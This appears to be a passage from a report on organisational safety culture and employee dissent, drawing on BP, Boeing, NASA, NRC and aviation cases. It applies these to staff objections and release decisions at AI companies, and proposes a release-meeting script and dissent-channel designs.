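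The five refineries differed in how much staff trusted their managers. The panel judged the atmosphere very open and trusting at Cherry Point, in Washington State, and generally so at Carson, in California. It found no such trust at Texas City, Toledo or Whiting, although Texas City and Whiting seemed to be improving. But at all five sites, including Cherry Point, it found tolerance of serious departures from safe practice and apparent complacency about serious risks. An assessor who measured only whether people felt able to speak up would have rated Cherry Point too highly.

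BP funded the panel and could comment on the facts in its report before publication, so an outsider might doubt its independence. But in *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board*, Merritt called the work thorough, independent and credible, and the findings were unfavorable to BP. A greater limitation was that the panel was instructed not to assign blame or investigate the cause of the explosion. For example, it lacked the information to say whether BP had ever deliberately withheld resources from safety. The Chemical Safety Board, which did investigate the cause, concluded that cost-cutting by BP and the previous owner had left the refinery vulnerable to a catastrophe.

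BP's chief executive, Browne, said of the company's process safety that "it wasn't excellent enough", according to Fox News' *Report Cites Unsafe Conditions at BP Refineries Before Deadly Texas City Explosion*. He promised to carry out the panel's recommendations, which included an independent monitor who would check whether BP had made the promised changes and report to its board every year for at least five years.

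### Boeing's expert panel in 2024

After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress ordered an outside review of Boeing's safety management and of the employees who certify aircraft on the regulator's behalf. The expert panel's report, published in February 2024, drew on survey results, over 250 interviews and more than 4,000 pages of company documents.

The panel found a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior management and the rest of the organisation on safety culture. Boeing had adopted Reason's five parts of a safety culture as its model, but the panel found their implementation inadequate and confusing. Procedures and training changed so often that employees could not keep up. Some staff doubted that the reporting systems would protect them from retaliation. Boeing had reorganised the management of its certifying employees, which reduced opportunities to interfere with their work. The panel thought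 that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff decisions.

At BP, combining the refineries' figures hid the problem from senior managers. Boeing's leaders announced a programme that many employees did not recognise in their daily work. An assessor who interviewed only executives would have written a favourable report on either company, and those executives might have been sincere.

### How well surveys predict accidents

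*Safety climate* is what employees think, at a given time, about how much their organisation values safety. Questionnaires can measure climate much more easily than they can measure the deeper assumptions that make up a culture. Researchers have pooled many questionnaire studies in meta-analyses to test whether climate scores predict accidents.

Safety climate scores predict accidents, but only modestly. In a 2006 meta-analysis, Sharon Clarke found a weak overall link between safety climate and accidents. The link held up across different settings only in studies that measured climate first and counted accidents afterwards. Michael Christian and colleagues reported in 2009 that a work group's shared view of safety climate was more strongly related to accidents than one person's view was. The pooled correlations for groups and organisations mostly lie between about −0.2 and −0.4, where 0 would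 mean no relation and −1 would mean that higher scores always went with fewer accidents. A correlation of −0.3 means that climate scores account for about 9 per cent of the variation in accidents. A poor score is a reason to investigate a team, but a team can score well and still be unsafe.

Accidents also change the scores. In a 2010 meta-analysis, Jeremy Beus and colleagues found that past injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate better than its safety climate predicted later injuries. People who have seen a colleague hurt think worse of their employer's commitment to safety, so a survey taken after an accident, including the Baker Panel's, partly reflects the accident. The 2004 Texas City survey is more valuable because it was taken before the explosion, although the refinery's earlier deaths probably influenced it.

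Beus and colleagues also found that poorly designed questionnaires distorted the results. Some included questions about things other than safety climate, which inflated the correlation. Among the topics covered, the most reliable predictor was whether employees thought management was committed to safety.

Most of these studies counted ordinary workplace injuries, the same kind of figure that misled BP. Catastrophes are too rare to study this way, and an AI company has hardly any workplace injuries to count. It could instead test whether its survey scores predict events that happen more often, such as agents gaining forbidden access, late discoveries of faulty tests or repeated audit findings. Until somebody does this, a claim that a particular score means an AI accident is less likely is a guess based on other industries.

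### Objections to the concept

Critics say that "culture" is too vague to be useful, because a company can blame almost any failure on it and promise almost any remedy. Kroll and colleagues repeat the sociologist Susan Silbey's warning that engineers often treat culture like an operating system they can install. They describe culture as norms and meanings, shaped by history and power, that affect which actions seem legitimate. For instance, a culture may allow a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but whether that decision stands depends on the organisation having already accepted that it will sometimes lose time or money for safety.

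Assessors can best answer the criticism that "safety culture" is vague by measuring practices and decisions, using the signs in the table. They could do the whole assessment without using the word "culture", but the word still helps explain why similar rules work differently in different places, as at BP's refineries, where staff trusted their managers at some sites but not at others.

Kroll and colleagues describe a practice at software companies that an outsider can check. Engineers who keep large online services running set an *error budget*, the amount of failure they will accept over a period. When a service exceeds it, delaying new features becomes acceptable. Leaders can often overrule the engineers, but the process is deliberately burdensome and requires a written review. An assessor can count the overrides and read the reviews. Kroll and colleagues caution that the arrangement works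 because companies benefit from a reputation for reliability. Where safety conflicts with a company's interests in both the short and the long term, they think pressure has to come from outside, for example from regulators.

A second criticism is that the concept is circular. Investigators see an accident, infer that the culture was bad, and then cite the bad culture as the cause. This is a fair criticism of many accident reports. It does not apply to the Texas City survey, in which consultants recorded workers' fears before the explosion, or to studies that measured safety climate before accidents occurred. The Baker Panel's findings are harder to interpret because the panel found similar weaknesses at all five refineries, but only Texas City had suffered a disaster on that scale. A weak culture may make a disaster more likely, but it does not determine where or when one will happen.

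Others object that talk of culture shifts blame to workers. A manager can use "our people need a better safety culture" to mean that operators are careless. Kroll and colleagues use Madeleine Elish's term *moral crumple zone* for a person who absorbs the blame for a larger system's failure. They cite the safety driver in a self-driving Uber car that killed a cyclist in 2018. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide, although the car's automated system had also failed to recognise the cyclist.

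The best answer to this objection comes from the Texas City investigation. The Chemical Safety Board traced the disaster to deficiencies at every level of the company. Although the operators had broken the start-up procedure, the Board argued that targeting their mistakes would miss the underlying causes. Assessors can avoid missing such causes by examining the board, the budget and the schedule before the behaviour of junior staff. However, the concept of safety culture can also protect executives, because if everyone shares responsibility for the culture, no executive has to answer for a particular decision. An assessor should therefore still record who decided what.

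### Scores for AI companies' documents

The most detailed public ratings of AI companies are based on documents. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria they derived from the work of Campos and colleagues. A score of 0 per cent means the framework never mentions the subject, and 100 per cent means it meets the highest standard. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

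Three of the criteria concerned culture. One was *tone from the top*, meaning leaders' stated commitment to managing risk. Anthropic, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati technology company G42 each scored 50 per cent on it, while Google DeepMind and Meta each scored 10 per cent.

Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or lower on *risk culture*. NVIDIA scored highest, at 75 per cent, for building awareness of risk into daily work, interviewing engineering teams about early warning signs and holding regular safety drills. Anthropic scored 50 per cent for mandatory training in information security, which is useful but is little evidence that staff can challenge a decision. xAI also scored 50 per cent, partly for saying it might survey its employees.

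Scores for *speak-up culture* varied the most. Anthropic and G42 each received 90 per cent, and Microsoft and xAI 75 per cent. Anthropic had promised an anonymous way to report breaches of its framework, protection from retaliation and a route to the board for complaints about the executive in charge of the framework. It had also promised not to impose non-disparagement obligations that could discourage current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly. OpenAI received 25 per cent because its framework mentioned a whistleblower policy without promising not to retaliate. The paper reports that eight companies scored 10 per cent or below, but its own figures allow for no more than seven.

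These scores measure what companies wrote, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that practice may be better or worse. A company may protect objectors well without saying so in its framework, or promise protection and fail to provide it. As an example of practice falling short, they cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a system card although its framework had committed it to share test results. The researchers scored only frameworks, so a promise in a staff handbook earned no credit, and they checked whether a framework described a process, not how good that process was.

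There are other reasons to treat the study's scores with caution. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had helped write G42's framework. Anthropic's scores are for a version of its framework that it replaced in February 2026. Public ratings may also encourage companies to add reassuring sentences, since adding a sentence is much easier than delaying a release. Companies with less capable models may find generous promises especially easy to make, because they face less pressure to act on them.

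An assessor who read BP's goal of "no accidents, no harm to people" would not have learned about the faulty alarms or the workers' fear at Texas City. AI companies' safety frameworks are more specific, so an assessor can test their claims. If a company promises anonymous reporting, the assessor can ask how many reports it received last year, how long it took to answer them and what changed. If it promises safety drills, the assessor can ask when the last one took place and what faults it exposed.

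## How to get people to speak

A promise not to punish objectors removes only one reason for silence. Many employees who see a hazard expect no punishment but think nobody will act on what they say. Others stay silent because they follow unwritten rules about speaking to a boss, which no manager taught them. A company needs to know which reason applies, because protection from retaliation does little to encourage people who think objecting is a waste of time.

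### Fear and futility

For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees in industries such as finance, consulting and advertising. Thirty-four (85 per cent) recalled at least one time when they felt unable to raise an important issue with their bosses. About half felt comfortable speaking up in general. The topic they most often avoided was the poor performance of a colleague or boss, followed by problems with how the organisation worked. One man at a non-profit said that he and his colleagues generally did not tell project directors about "holes in the research process".

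When interviewers asked 40 part-time business students why they had stayed silent, 30 per cent said they feared a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer", and 27.5 per cent feared damaging a relationship they relied on. Another 25 per cent thought speaking would make no difference, 22.5 per cent feared retaliation such as losing a promotion, and 20 per cent worried about harming somebody else. Most gave more than one reason. All 40 had volunteered, and the gap between futility and retaliation is a single person, so the interviews are better evidence of the range of motives than of their ranking.

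A manager can forbid retaliation without reducing employees' fear of being labeled a "troublemaker". In Milliken and colleagues' account, coworkers stop trusting the person with that label, leave them out of discussions and help them less. The person's work then suffers, and eventually so does their career, even though nobody decided to punish them.

Larger surveys also suggest that futility is at least as common a reason for silence as fear. In the 2009 Cornell National Social Survey, quoted in Lean Blog's *Is Fear the Only Reason Employees Don't Speak Up at Work?* (2015), 26 per cent of respondents had withheld problems or ideas because speaking seemed futile, and 20 per cent because they feared the consequences. In one multinational company, futility was 1.8 times as common as fear. Detert, Burris and Harrison point out that fear kept people quiet about ordinary problems and improvements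 as well as scandals.

UNC Executive Development's *Employees Have a Voice* explains that futility and fear need different remedies. Managers have to counter futility by telling people what happened to their ideas and, if managers dropped an idea, why. To address fear, they have to protect people who raise bad ideas or sensitive subjects. A manager who thanks everyone who objects but never changes anything addresses only the fear. On the eve of the Challenger launch, Roger Boisjoly argued his case at length before he saw "no point" in going on, so another assurance that he could speak freely would hardly have helped.

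Silence also benefits people at once, while its harms come later or fall on someone else. Edmondson (2023), a Harvard professor who studies how teams learn, observes that people avoid looking ignorant by not asking questions, and avoid looking negative by not criticising. She quotes a business graduate who watched an executive praise his firm's purchase of a company it had never bought. The acquisitions team did not correct him. However, Edmondson considers silence about unimportant or off-topic matters productive.

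### Unspoken rules about speaking up

Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, studied beliefs about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate that people take for granted and seldom examine. They began with interviews at a large corporation, 190 of them according to Larsen, in *In the Presence of Power*. Five beliefs kept recurring:

- The boss devised the current way of working and will take any suggestion as personal criticism.
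- Nobody should raise a problem without solid data or a complete solution.
- Speaking up in front of the boss's own superiors is disloyal.
- Speaking up in front of others embarrasses the boss.
- People who speak up damage their careers.

A second study used a survey to check whether the beliefs were common elsewhere, and two more developed questionnaires to measure them. The beliefs helped to predict who stayed silent even after Detert and Edmondson had controlled for other known causes. Several of the warnings that failed before accidents fit the list. For example, Rodney Rocha did not send his email about Columbia because he did not want to bypass the chain of command. The belief that people need solid data before they speak up is particularly harmful in safety work, where people often object early in order to get the data.

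An open-door policy may not get someone who holds these beliefs to speak. Knoll, Neves and colleagues explain in *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate* that people can recognise such a belief when asked about it, yet not notice that it is guiding them. A manager can therefore contradict the belief explicitly, for example by saying, "Tell me about a problem even if you have no idea how to fix it."

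Researchers disagree about how far an employer can change these beliefs. Glassenberg (2012), in *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work*, studied four organisations and found that members of the same team did not hold especially similar beliefs. He concluded that the workplace had little effect on them, which fits the idea that people learn them from parents, teachers and coaches. Knoll and colleagues surveyed 696 employees in 129 teams and 67 organisations and found that people in the same team or organisation did tend to hold similar beliefs. Teams whose managers seemed less open held them more strongly. This survey is the better guide to whether workplaces differ because it covers many more organisations. But the researchers measured everything at one time, so they could not show that a more open manager would change anybody's beliefs.

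A leader should ask for objections in private as well as in a full room, because the rule about public embarrassment applies most strongly in front of a group.

### Which leaders matter

People who feel powerless tend to keep quiet. Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan found this in a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey across many industries, according to NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up*. IEDP's *Why Don’t Employees Speak-Up?* adds that the effect was much smaller among people who saw their supervisor as open to input. In a hospital study by Mona Weiss, nurses spoke up far less than physicians, although they understood how serious the problem was. They told her afterwards that they "did not dare to challenge the surgeon", according to strategy+business' *Create a workplace where everyone feels comfortable speaking up*.

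Leaders above the direct supervisor also affect whether staff speak up. James Detert and Linda Treviño interviewed 89 people in four units of a high-tech company about what made speaking up safe or worthwhile. Psych Safety's *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups* reports that interviewees mentioned leaders two to five levels above them nearly as often as their own boss. Training team leads to listen may therefore change little at an AI company if a vice president mocks one objection at a staff meeting.

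Managers also feel pressure to stay silent. *Sounds of Silence*, by Morrison and Milliken, reports a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29 per cent of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly. Supervisors can listen kindly to bad news and still be too afraid to pass it on.

Employees also speak up more when they believe leaders can develop, because they think it will have more effect, according to four studies by Zhang and Haselhuhn (2026) in *Implicit theories of leadership malleability*. The link was weaker for warnings about failure than for suggestions for improvement, so a company that collects plenty of product ideas may not be hearing about hazards.

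### Why few reports can be bad news

In the 1990s Edmondson joined a study of medication errors in hospitals. She surveyed the staff of eight wards and expected the better teams to make fewer errors, but the teams with better leadership and working relationships had more recorded errors. Recorded error rates differed about tenfold between wards.

She then wondered whether the good teams "don't make more mistakes; they report more", as she puts it in *The Fearless Organization* (extracts at Coaching for Leaders). A research assistant who did not know the survey scores observed the wards. He found that people in the better teams talked openly about the risk of errors and looked for new ways to catch them. In the other teams people were more inclined to keep mistakes to themselves.

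Edmondson admitted that this insight was far from proven. The study covered only eight wards, and nobody could count the errors that everyone had missed or hidden. It shows that recorded errors can mislead anyone who uses them to rank teams, but not that the better teams made fewer mistakes.

The number of reports equals the number of events multiplied by the share that people report. Suppose one team has 20 near misses and reports 90 per cent of them, while another has 40 and reports 20 per cent. The first team files 18 reports and the second files 8, so an executive who treats a low count as good news will praise the team that had twice as many near misses.

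To tell whether a low number of reports means few problems or silent staff, a company needs a second count that does not depend on people's willingness to report. An AI company could compare staff reports with its automatic logs. If the logs record 30 cases of agents gaining forbidden access in three months and staff reported four, the company learns that most of these cases went unreported, as well as how often its agents gain such access. When a company starts to encourage reporting, it should expect the number of reports to rise, and a manager whose bonus depends on a low number has a reason to prevent that.

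### What one ally changes

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked groups of students which of three lines matched a fourth. People who judged the lines alone almost never made a mistake. In each group, all but one of the students worked for Asch, and on 12 of 18 rounds they gave the same wrong answer aloud before the real participant's turn. The 123 real participants went along with the group in about 37 per cent of their answers on those rounds, though about a quarter of them never did.

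Asch then gave the participant an ally who answered correctly, and errors fell to about a quarter of their former level. Errors rose sharply again when the ally joined the majority partway through. In one variation, participants' errors dropped to 9 per cent even though the other dissenter chose a line that was further off than the majority's choice. Participants also gave in far less often when they could write their answers privately.

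Asch's subjects did not risk their jobs by disagreeing, and the correct line was obvious. In 1996 Robert Baron and colleagues tested the effect of higher stakes. They asked students to pick a suspect out of a line-up while confederates gave wrong answers, and told some of the students that accuracy was important and would earn a prize. The higher stakes cut conformity from 33 to 16 per cent when the task was easy, but raised it from 35 to 51 per cent when the students saw the pictures too briefly to be sure. A dispute about an ambiguous safety test resembles the harder task, so leaders should not count on the seriousness of a decision to make people speak their minds.

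### Ways to invite a challenge

A *devil's advocate* is a member the group appoints to argue against its plan, whatever that person believes. In 1986 David Schweiger and colleagues asked groups of business students to solve a company's problem. Judges preferred the recommendations of groups with a devil's advocate to those of groups that sought agreement. But the groups that sought agreement were happier with the result, which may be one reason companies seldom keep up the practice.

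Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, compared devil's advocates, who are assigned to disagree, with people who really disagreed. In experiments published in 2001, small groups discussed a legal compensation case, and she measured the number and quality of the other members' ideas. A real dissenter stimulated better thinking than a devil's advocate did, even when the devil's advocate privately held the view they had been told to argue. Hearing a devil's advocate could also lead people to think of more reasons for what they already believed.

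Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues reached a similar result in 2002 with about 200 managers and other employees. Groups that agreed from the start mostly asked for information that supported their choice. A devil's advocate reduced this bias, but real disagreement reduced it more. None of these experiments tested decisions that affected lives or jobs, and a dissenter in a company has to keep working there afterwards. Still, the experiments give leaders good reason to look first for someone who already disagrees, and to use a devil's advocate only if they can't find one. Using a devil's advocate does harm if leaders then claim that the plan has survived a challenge.

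In a *pre-mortem*, the members of a team imagine that their project has already failed, and each writes down why. The psychologist Gary Klein, who popularised the method in 2007, wrote that people were 30 per cent better at identifying reasons for an outcome when they imagined it had already happened. In the 1989 experiments behind that figure, Deborah Mitchell and colleagues counted the reasons people gave but did not establish that the reasons were right. In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 people to assess a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. A pre-mortem lowered people's confidence in the plan more than criticising it or listing its pros and cons did, but the researchers did not test whether the plan deserved less confidence.

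The evidence for pre-mortems is thin, so the case for using them in high-stakes decisions rests mostly on how they change the meeting. Everyone in a pre-mortem has to predict failure, so nobody looks disloyal for doing so, as they would in an ordinary review. Nobody needs solid data to take part, either. A short version takes about 15 minutes, so the thin evidence is not a strong objection to it.

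Aviation has gone furthest in training people to challenge a superior. In December 1978, a United Airlines crew circled near Portland, Oregon, while the captain dealt with a landing-gear problem. The first officer and flight engineer mentioned the falling fuel level but didn't insist that the captain act on it, and the aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. Investigators recommended training captains to involve their crews and junior crew members to be assertive. Airlines developed this into *crew resource management*. It teaches captains to ask for challenges and crews to make them in four steps: get the captain's attention, state the concern, propose an action and ask for agreement. A flight engineer might say, "Captain, I'm worried about fuel. We have fifteen minutes left. We should land now. Do you agree?"

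Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 studies of this training in 2001. Crews generally liked it, learned from it and behaved differently in simulators or in flight. The reviewers could not establish that it had reduced accidents, which are too rare and have too many causes to compare easily. It is still the only one of these methods that researchers have tested widely on people doing dangerous work. It is less certain to work at an AI company. Airlines repeat the training throughout a pilot's career, and the crew face the same danger as the captain. Pilots also have agreed limits for fuel, height and speed, so a first officer can point to a number. Staff at an AI company need to have similar limits agreed before a release meeting, or their challenge will start an argument about what counts as a problem.

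### Pressures on staff at AI companies

Employees of AI companies have described several ways that objecting can hurt them, most clearly by putting their equity at risk. Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's agreement not to criticise the company, told the New York Times that he had been prepared to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. OpenAI later dropped the threat to take back shares, but ordinary vesting still gives employees a reason to wait before speaking out. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic two months before his first shares were due. Both men spoke out despite what they stood to lose, so their cases don't show how many colleagues stayed silent because of it.

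People can stay silent out of loyalty to a mission, even when they are not afraid. In 2024 Gladstone AI published a report for the US State Department after speaking with more than 200 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. Some employees privately described a lax approach to safety or poor containment. One of the report's writers told Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*, that many of them expected to lose their influence over key decisions if they went public. The report did not name the employees or their companies, and it argued for strict regulation, so it cannot show how common the view was.

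Employees may stay quiet to save their influence for a more important decision. This is sensible for one person but bad for the company if everyone does it, and someone who waits can always find a reason to wait again. Companies such as Anthropic argue that careful developers should stay at the frontier because less careful ones will otherwise lead. An employee who accepts this may think that a delay would help a more reckless rival and that an objection would threaten the mission.

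Fast growth also makes it harder to object. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025, wrote that it had grown from just over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 in a year, and that growing so fast broke the company's ways of communicating and reporting. At that rate, about two-thirds of the staff have been there for less than a year. Of the people Milliken and colleagues interviewed, 32.5 per cent blamed their silence on their own inexperience, short service or low rank. Growth also leaves less time to press an objection. David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports at OpenAI, said the pace of work had made it next to impossible to stay and fight for change.

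Staff may find it hard to question growth itself. Detert's *What You Still Can't Say at Work*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, lists "I think we're growing and making enough money right now" among the remarks that break the "deep rules" of most organisations. An engineer who asks for another month of testing before a lucrative release comes close to saying that.

Few companies train frontier models, and people move between them, so staff who speak up could become known as troublemakers at most of the places where they might do the same work. But the most sought-after researchers can find a new job quickly, which gives them bargaining power that a less well-known tester lacks. A company that judges its openness by how freely these researchers speak will therefore overestimate it.

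Staff at these companies discuss danger among themselves, as their reactions to Coxon's post showed. In interviews by Milliken and colleagues, 26 of the 34 people who had kept quiet about an issue thought colleagues knew of it and were also uncomfortable raising it. At an AI company whose leaders warn of extinction, staff probably find it easier to say that AI may kill everyone than to say in a meeting that the next release is not ready.

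### A script for one release meeting

The following script is for an hour-long meeting on Monday about a model due for release on Thursday. It combines private writing, a pre-mortem, real dissent and an ally. Nobody has tested the whole sequence, so a company that adopts it should keep records and check whether decisions change. The chair should not be the executive who will make the decision.

| When | Who speaks | What the chair asks or says | What the note-taker writes down |
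|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | Nobody; each person writes alone to the note-taker | "Would you release this model on Thursday? What is the weakest part of the evidence?" | All the answers, without names, in one list |
| First 5 minutes | The chair | "We are here to see whether the evidence shows that this model is safe to release. Nobody has to prove that it is dangerous." | The safety claim, in one sentence |
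| Next 10 minutes | The people who ran the tests, most junior first | "Which result do you trust least? What did you not have time to run?" | Each doubtful or missing test |
| Next 15 minutes | Everyone writes for five minutes, then reads out one cause each | "It is six months from now, and this model has done serious harm. What happened?" | Each cause, and the test that would have caught it, or "none" |
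| Next 15 minutes | Anyone with a doubt, then a colleague who had not raised it | To the first: "What have you seen?" To the second: "Suppose this is right. What would follow?" | The objection in the objector's own words |
| Next 10 minutes | The managers responsible for the release | "What evidence answers this?" | The answer, or "no answer yet" |
| Last 5 minutes | The deciding executive, for the first time; then the objector | To the executive: "What have you decided, and why?" To the objector: "Have we written down what you meant?" | The decision, the reasons, and a name and date for each open question |

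Suppose the engineer whose test for dangerous behaviour gave inconsistent results attends this meeting. On Sunday she writes that she would not release the model, and two others name the same test as the weakest evidence. On Monday, before she speaks, she learns that others also doubt the test. When her turn comes, she says that the model passed the test on three days and failed it on two, and that she does not know why. The chair asks a colleague from another team what would follow if she is right. He answers that the published safety claim would rest on a test whose results nobody can reproduce.

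The product manager replies that the average result is within the limit. The note-taker reads the objection back, and it is clear to everyone that the average does not explain the two failures, so the note-taker records "no answer yet". The executive decides to wait for repeat runs and gives the engineer until Wednesday night. The runs show that a fault in the scoring software caused the failures, and the company releases the model on Thursday as planned. The chair opens the next release meeting by telling everyone what the engineer raised, how long it took to check and what the company fixed.

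## How to build a dissent channel

A release meeting can deal with an objection only if the objector is in the room and the decision is still open. Someone who learns of a hazard between meetings, or who has already lost the argument with a manager, needs a *dissent channel*, a formal route by which the company must receive, examine and answer an objection. The hotlines that many companies have for fraud and harassment are poorly suited to this, because misconduct investigators look for broken rules, and many safety objections concern decisions that sensible people made in good faith without breaking any.

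### The design choices

A company first has to decide what staff may raise through the channel. It can accept only reports that its safety framework has been breached, so that the examiner can check the facts against a written text. But a decision can follow the framework and still be dangerous, and if the company later loosens the framework, it also narrows the channel. A channel open to any doubt about safety allows staff to report missing tests and unexplained results, but it also admits complaints about product strategy that nobody can settle. The company can keep a broad channel manageable by asking each objector to name the disputed decision, the evidence and the change they want.

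Contractors, outside testers and people who recently left the company should be able to use the dissent channel, as well as employees. All 15 people killed at Texas City were contractors, and a contractor raised concerns about Titan in 2022. Some of these people will know less about the reasons for the company's decisions, and some former employees will have grievances. Sending contractors to their own employer first is a more serious problem, because that employer may not want to annoy a client.

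Every possible recipient of an objection has a drawback. A manager understands the work but may have made the disputed decision. A board member can overrule managers but rarely has the time or knowledge to assess a test. Company lawyers can handle a confidential report, but their client is the company. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, makes this point about lawyers in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), citing advice from the National Whistleblower Center. A channel with a single recipient fails when that person is the subject of the concern. A company therefore needs at least two recipients in different reporting lines, and a rule that nobody handles an objection to their own decision.

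Signed objections are the easiest to examine because the examiner can ask the objector questions, but anonymous channels bring in people who would otherwise stay silent. Some reporting tools provide much of both benefits by letting an investigator exchange messages with a reporter without learning who they are. These tools don't help if only three people have seen a test result, because the investigator can then guess who wrote the report. A small team may do better with a confidential channel, in which one trusted official knows who objected and puts the question to everyone else as their own.

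The deadline for answering a safety objection should fall before the release or test in question. A promise of an update within 30 days is little use to someone who objects to a release planned for Thursday. A deadline also fails if the company can meet it with a polite message that doesn't address the objection. If no answer comes in time, whether the work must wait depends on who has stop authority.

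The person who examines a dissent has to understand the evidence and must not have made the disputed decision. At a frontier developer, few people may meet both conditions, because those who understand a test usually work on it or report to someone who does. Outside specialists are more independent, but they take longer to bring in and need access to secrets. A small panel can include both staff and outside specialists, but it loses its value if the executive whose decision is in dispute picks all its members.

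The person who made the decision should sign the written reply, so that they have to defend their reasons under their own name. If a compliance officer replies instead, the objector may learn only that the review is over. An objector who finds the reply inadequate should be able to appeal once, to someone who neither made nor reviewed the decision, so that one poor review doesn't end the matter. Appeals should be limited because a determined objector can otherwise keep senior staff busy for months on a point they have already answered.

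Finally, the company should keep a register of each objection, its evidence, the reply and the result, let the board read it, and publish the total number of objections and results. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a call for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits. This is only a correlation, and well-run companies may simply have both more reports and fewer legal problems, but it gives a board some reason to welcome more reports. Published totals can mislead readers who take a low number as good news, and detailed case summaries can identify objectors if there are only a few cases.

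### The nuclear regulator's panels

Engineers at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power stations, can formally object to its decisions under two internal rules, Management Directives 10.158 and 10.159. If a document needs an engineer's agreement, the engineer can refuse and give written reasons, which the NRC calls a *non-concurrence*. Managers have to respond in writing, and the official who approves the document sees both the objection and the response. An AI company could add this step to its sign-off for system cards with very little extra work.

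An employee files a *differing professional opinion* to challenge a position that the agency has already taken. The employee describes the position on a form, explains why it is wrong and says what could happen if the agency keeps it. A programme manager checks that the matter qualifies. Allegations of wrongdoing do not qualify and go to the inspector general.

The head of the responsible office then appoints a panel of three people who had no part in the decision, normally including one from a list the employee proposes. The panel agrees a summary of the issues with the employee, investigates and writes a report. The office head decides and explains the decision in writing. The employee can appeal to the executive director for operations, the NRC's most senior staff official. The NRC publishes a short summary of the outcome, and the employee can ask it to release the whole file.

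The NRC aims to decide within 120 days of accepting a case, but it can take longer. Michael Peck, a former senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon power station in California, filed an opinion in July 2013. He argued that newly studied earthquake faults could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for, and that it should shut down until its owner showed that the safety equipment would survive. The panel disagreed with him, and the office head then rejected his view in May 2014. The Associated Press published his concerns that August. In September, the executive director rejected his appeal, and the NRC then released the file.

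Peck lost, but unlike the Thiokol engineers, he received a written answer from people who had not made the original decision. Two weaknesses of the process were that it took 14 months while the plant kept running and that the head of the office whose position he disputed made the first decision.

In February 2016 seven NRC electrical engineers took a different route and petitioned the agency as private citizens, using a procedure open to the public. They were worried that a power supply fault could disable safety equipment, as had happened at the Byron plant in Illinois in 2012. In 2018 the NRC's Office of Enforcement completed a study of reprisal against staff who raised differing views, which included employees' accounts of being penalised. The agency had a careful written procedure for dissent, but not every employee trusted it.

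### NASA's joint memo

After the loss of Columbia, NASA wrote a right of dissent into NPR 7120.5, its rules for managing spaceflight projects. Team members who disagree with a decision can accept it, support it while still disagreeing, or dissent formally. In a formal dissent, the two sides write a joint memo that sets out the facts they agree on and each side's position, reasons and recommendation.

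They take the memo to the next level of management, and the dissenter can appeal as far as the NASA administrator. Managers must document their decision, give it to the dissenter and keep it in the project's records. If there is no time for a memo, the two sides can argue the case orally in front of the affected organisations and write it up afterwards.

The joint memo addresses a problem from the eve of the Challenger launch, when two Marshall managers left the same call with different ideas of what Thiokol was recommending. To write the memo, both sides have to work out exactly where they disagree. But the dissenter must object by name and then cooperate with the manager they oppose. Rodney Rocha might have found that as hard as sending the email he wrote about Columbia, which he never sent.

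Senior NASA officials have used their right to object. In June 2006 the agency's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, declined to approve the launch of the shuttle Discovery because foam could still come off parts of its fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. The two men put their objections in writing but did not press them further, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew safely that July, which does not prove that Griffin judged the risk correctly. But he knew about the objections when he decided, unlike Moore and Aldrich in 1986. Scolese and O'Connor were near the top of the agency, so their case is weak evidence of how a junior engineer would fare.

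### Confidential reports to a third party

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the ground. The crew reported the near miss to United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

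The FAA set up a national reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA had no power to punish them, so it took over the reports in 1976. In the Aviation Safety Reporting System, pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send NASA an account of what went wrong. Analysts with aviation experience read it and may call the reporter with questions. They then remove the identifying details and return the part of the form with the reporter's name, so NASA no longer holds it. They alert the FAA and others to urgent hazards, and add selected reports to a public database.

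The FAA will also generally not fine reporters or suspend their licence for an unintentional violation if they reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents, or people whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. The system has received more than two million reports, with roughly 100,000 a year recently. This volume suggests that aviation workers trust the system, although the protection from penalties is also a strong incentive to use it. Nobody can calculate accident risks from these reports, because people choose what to report.

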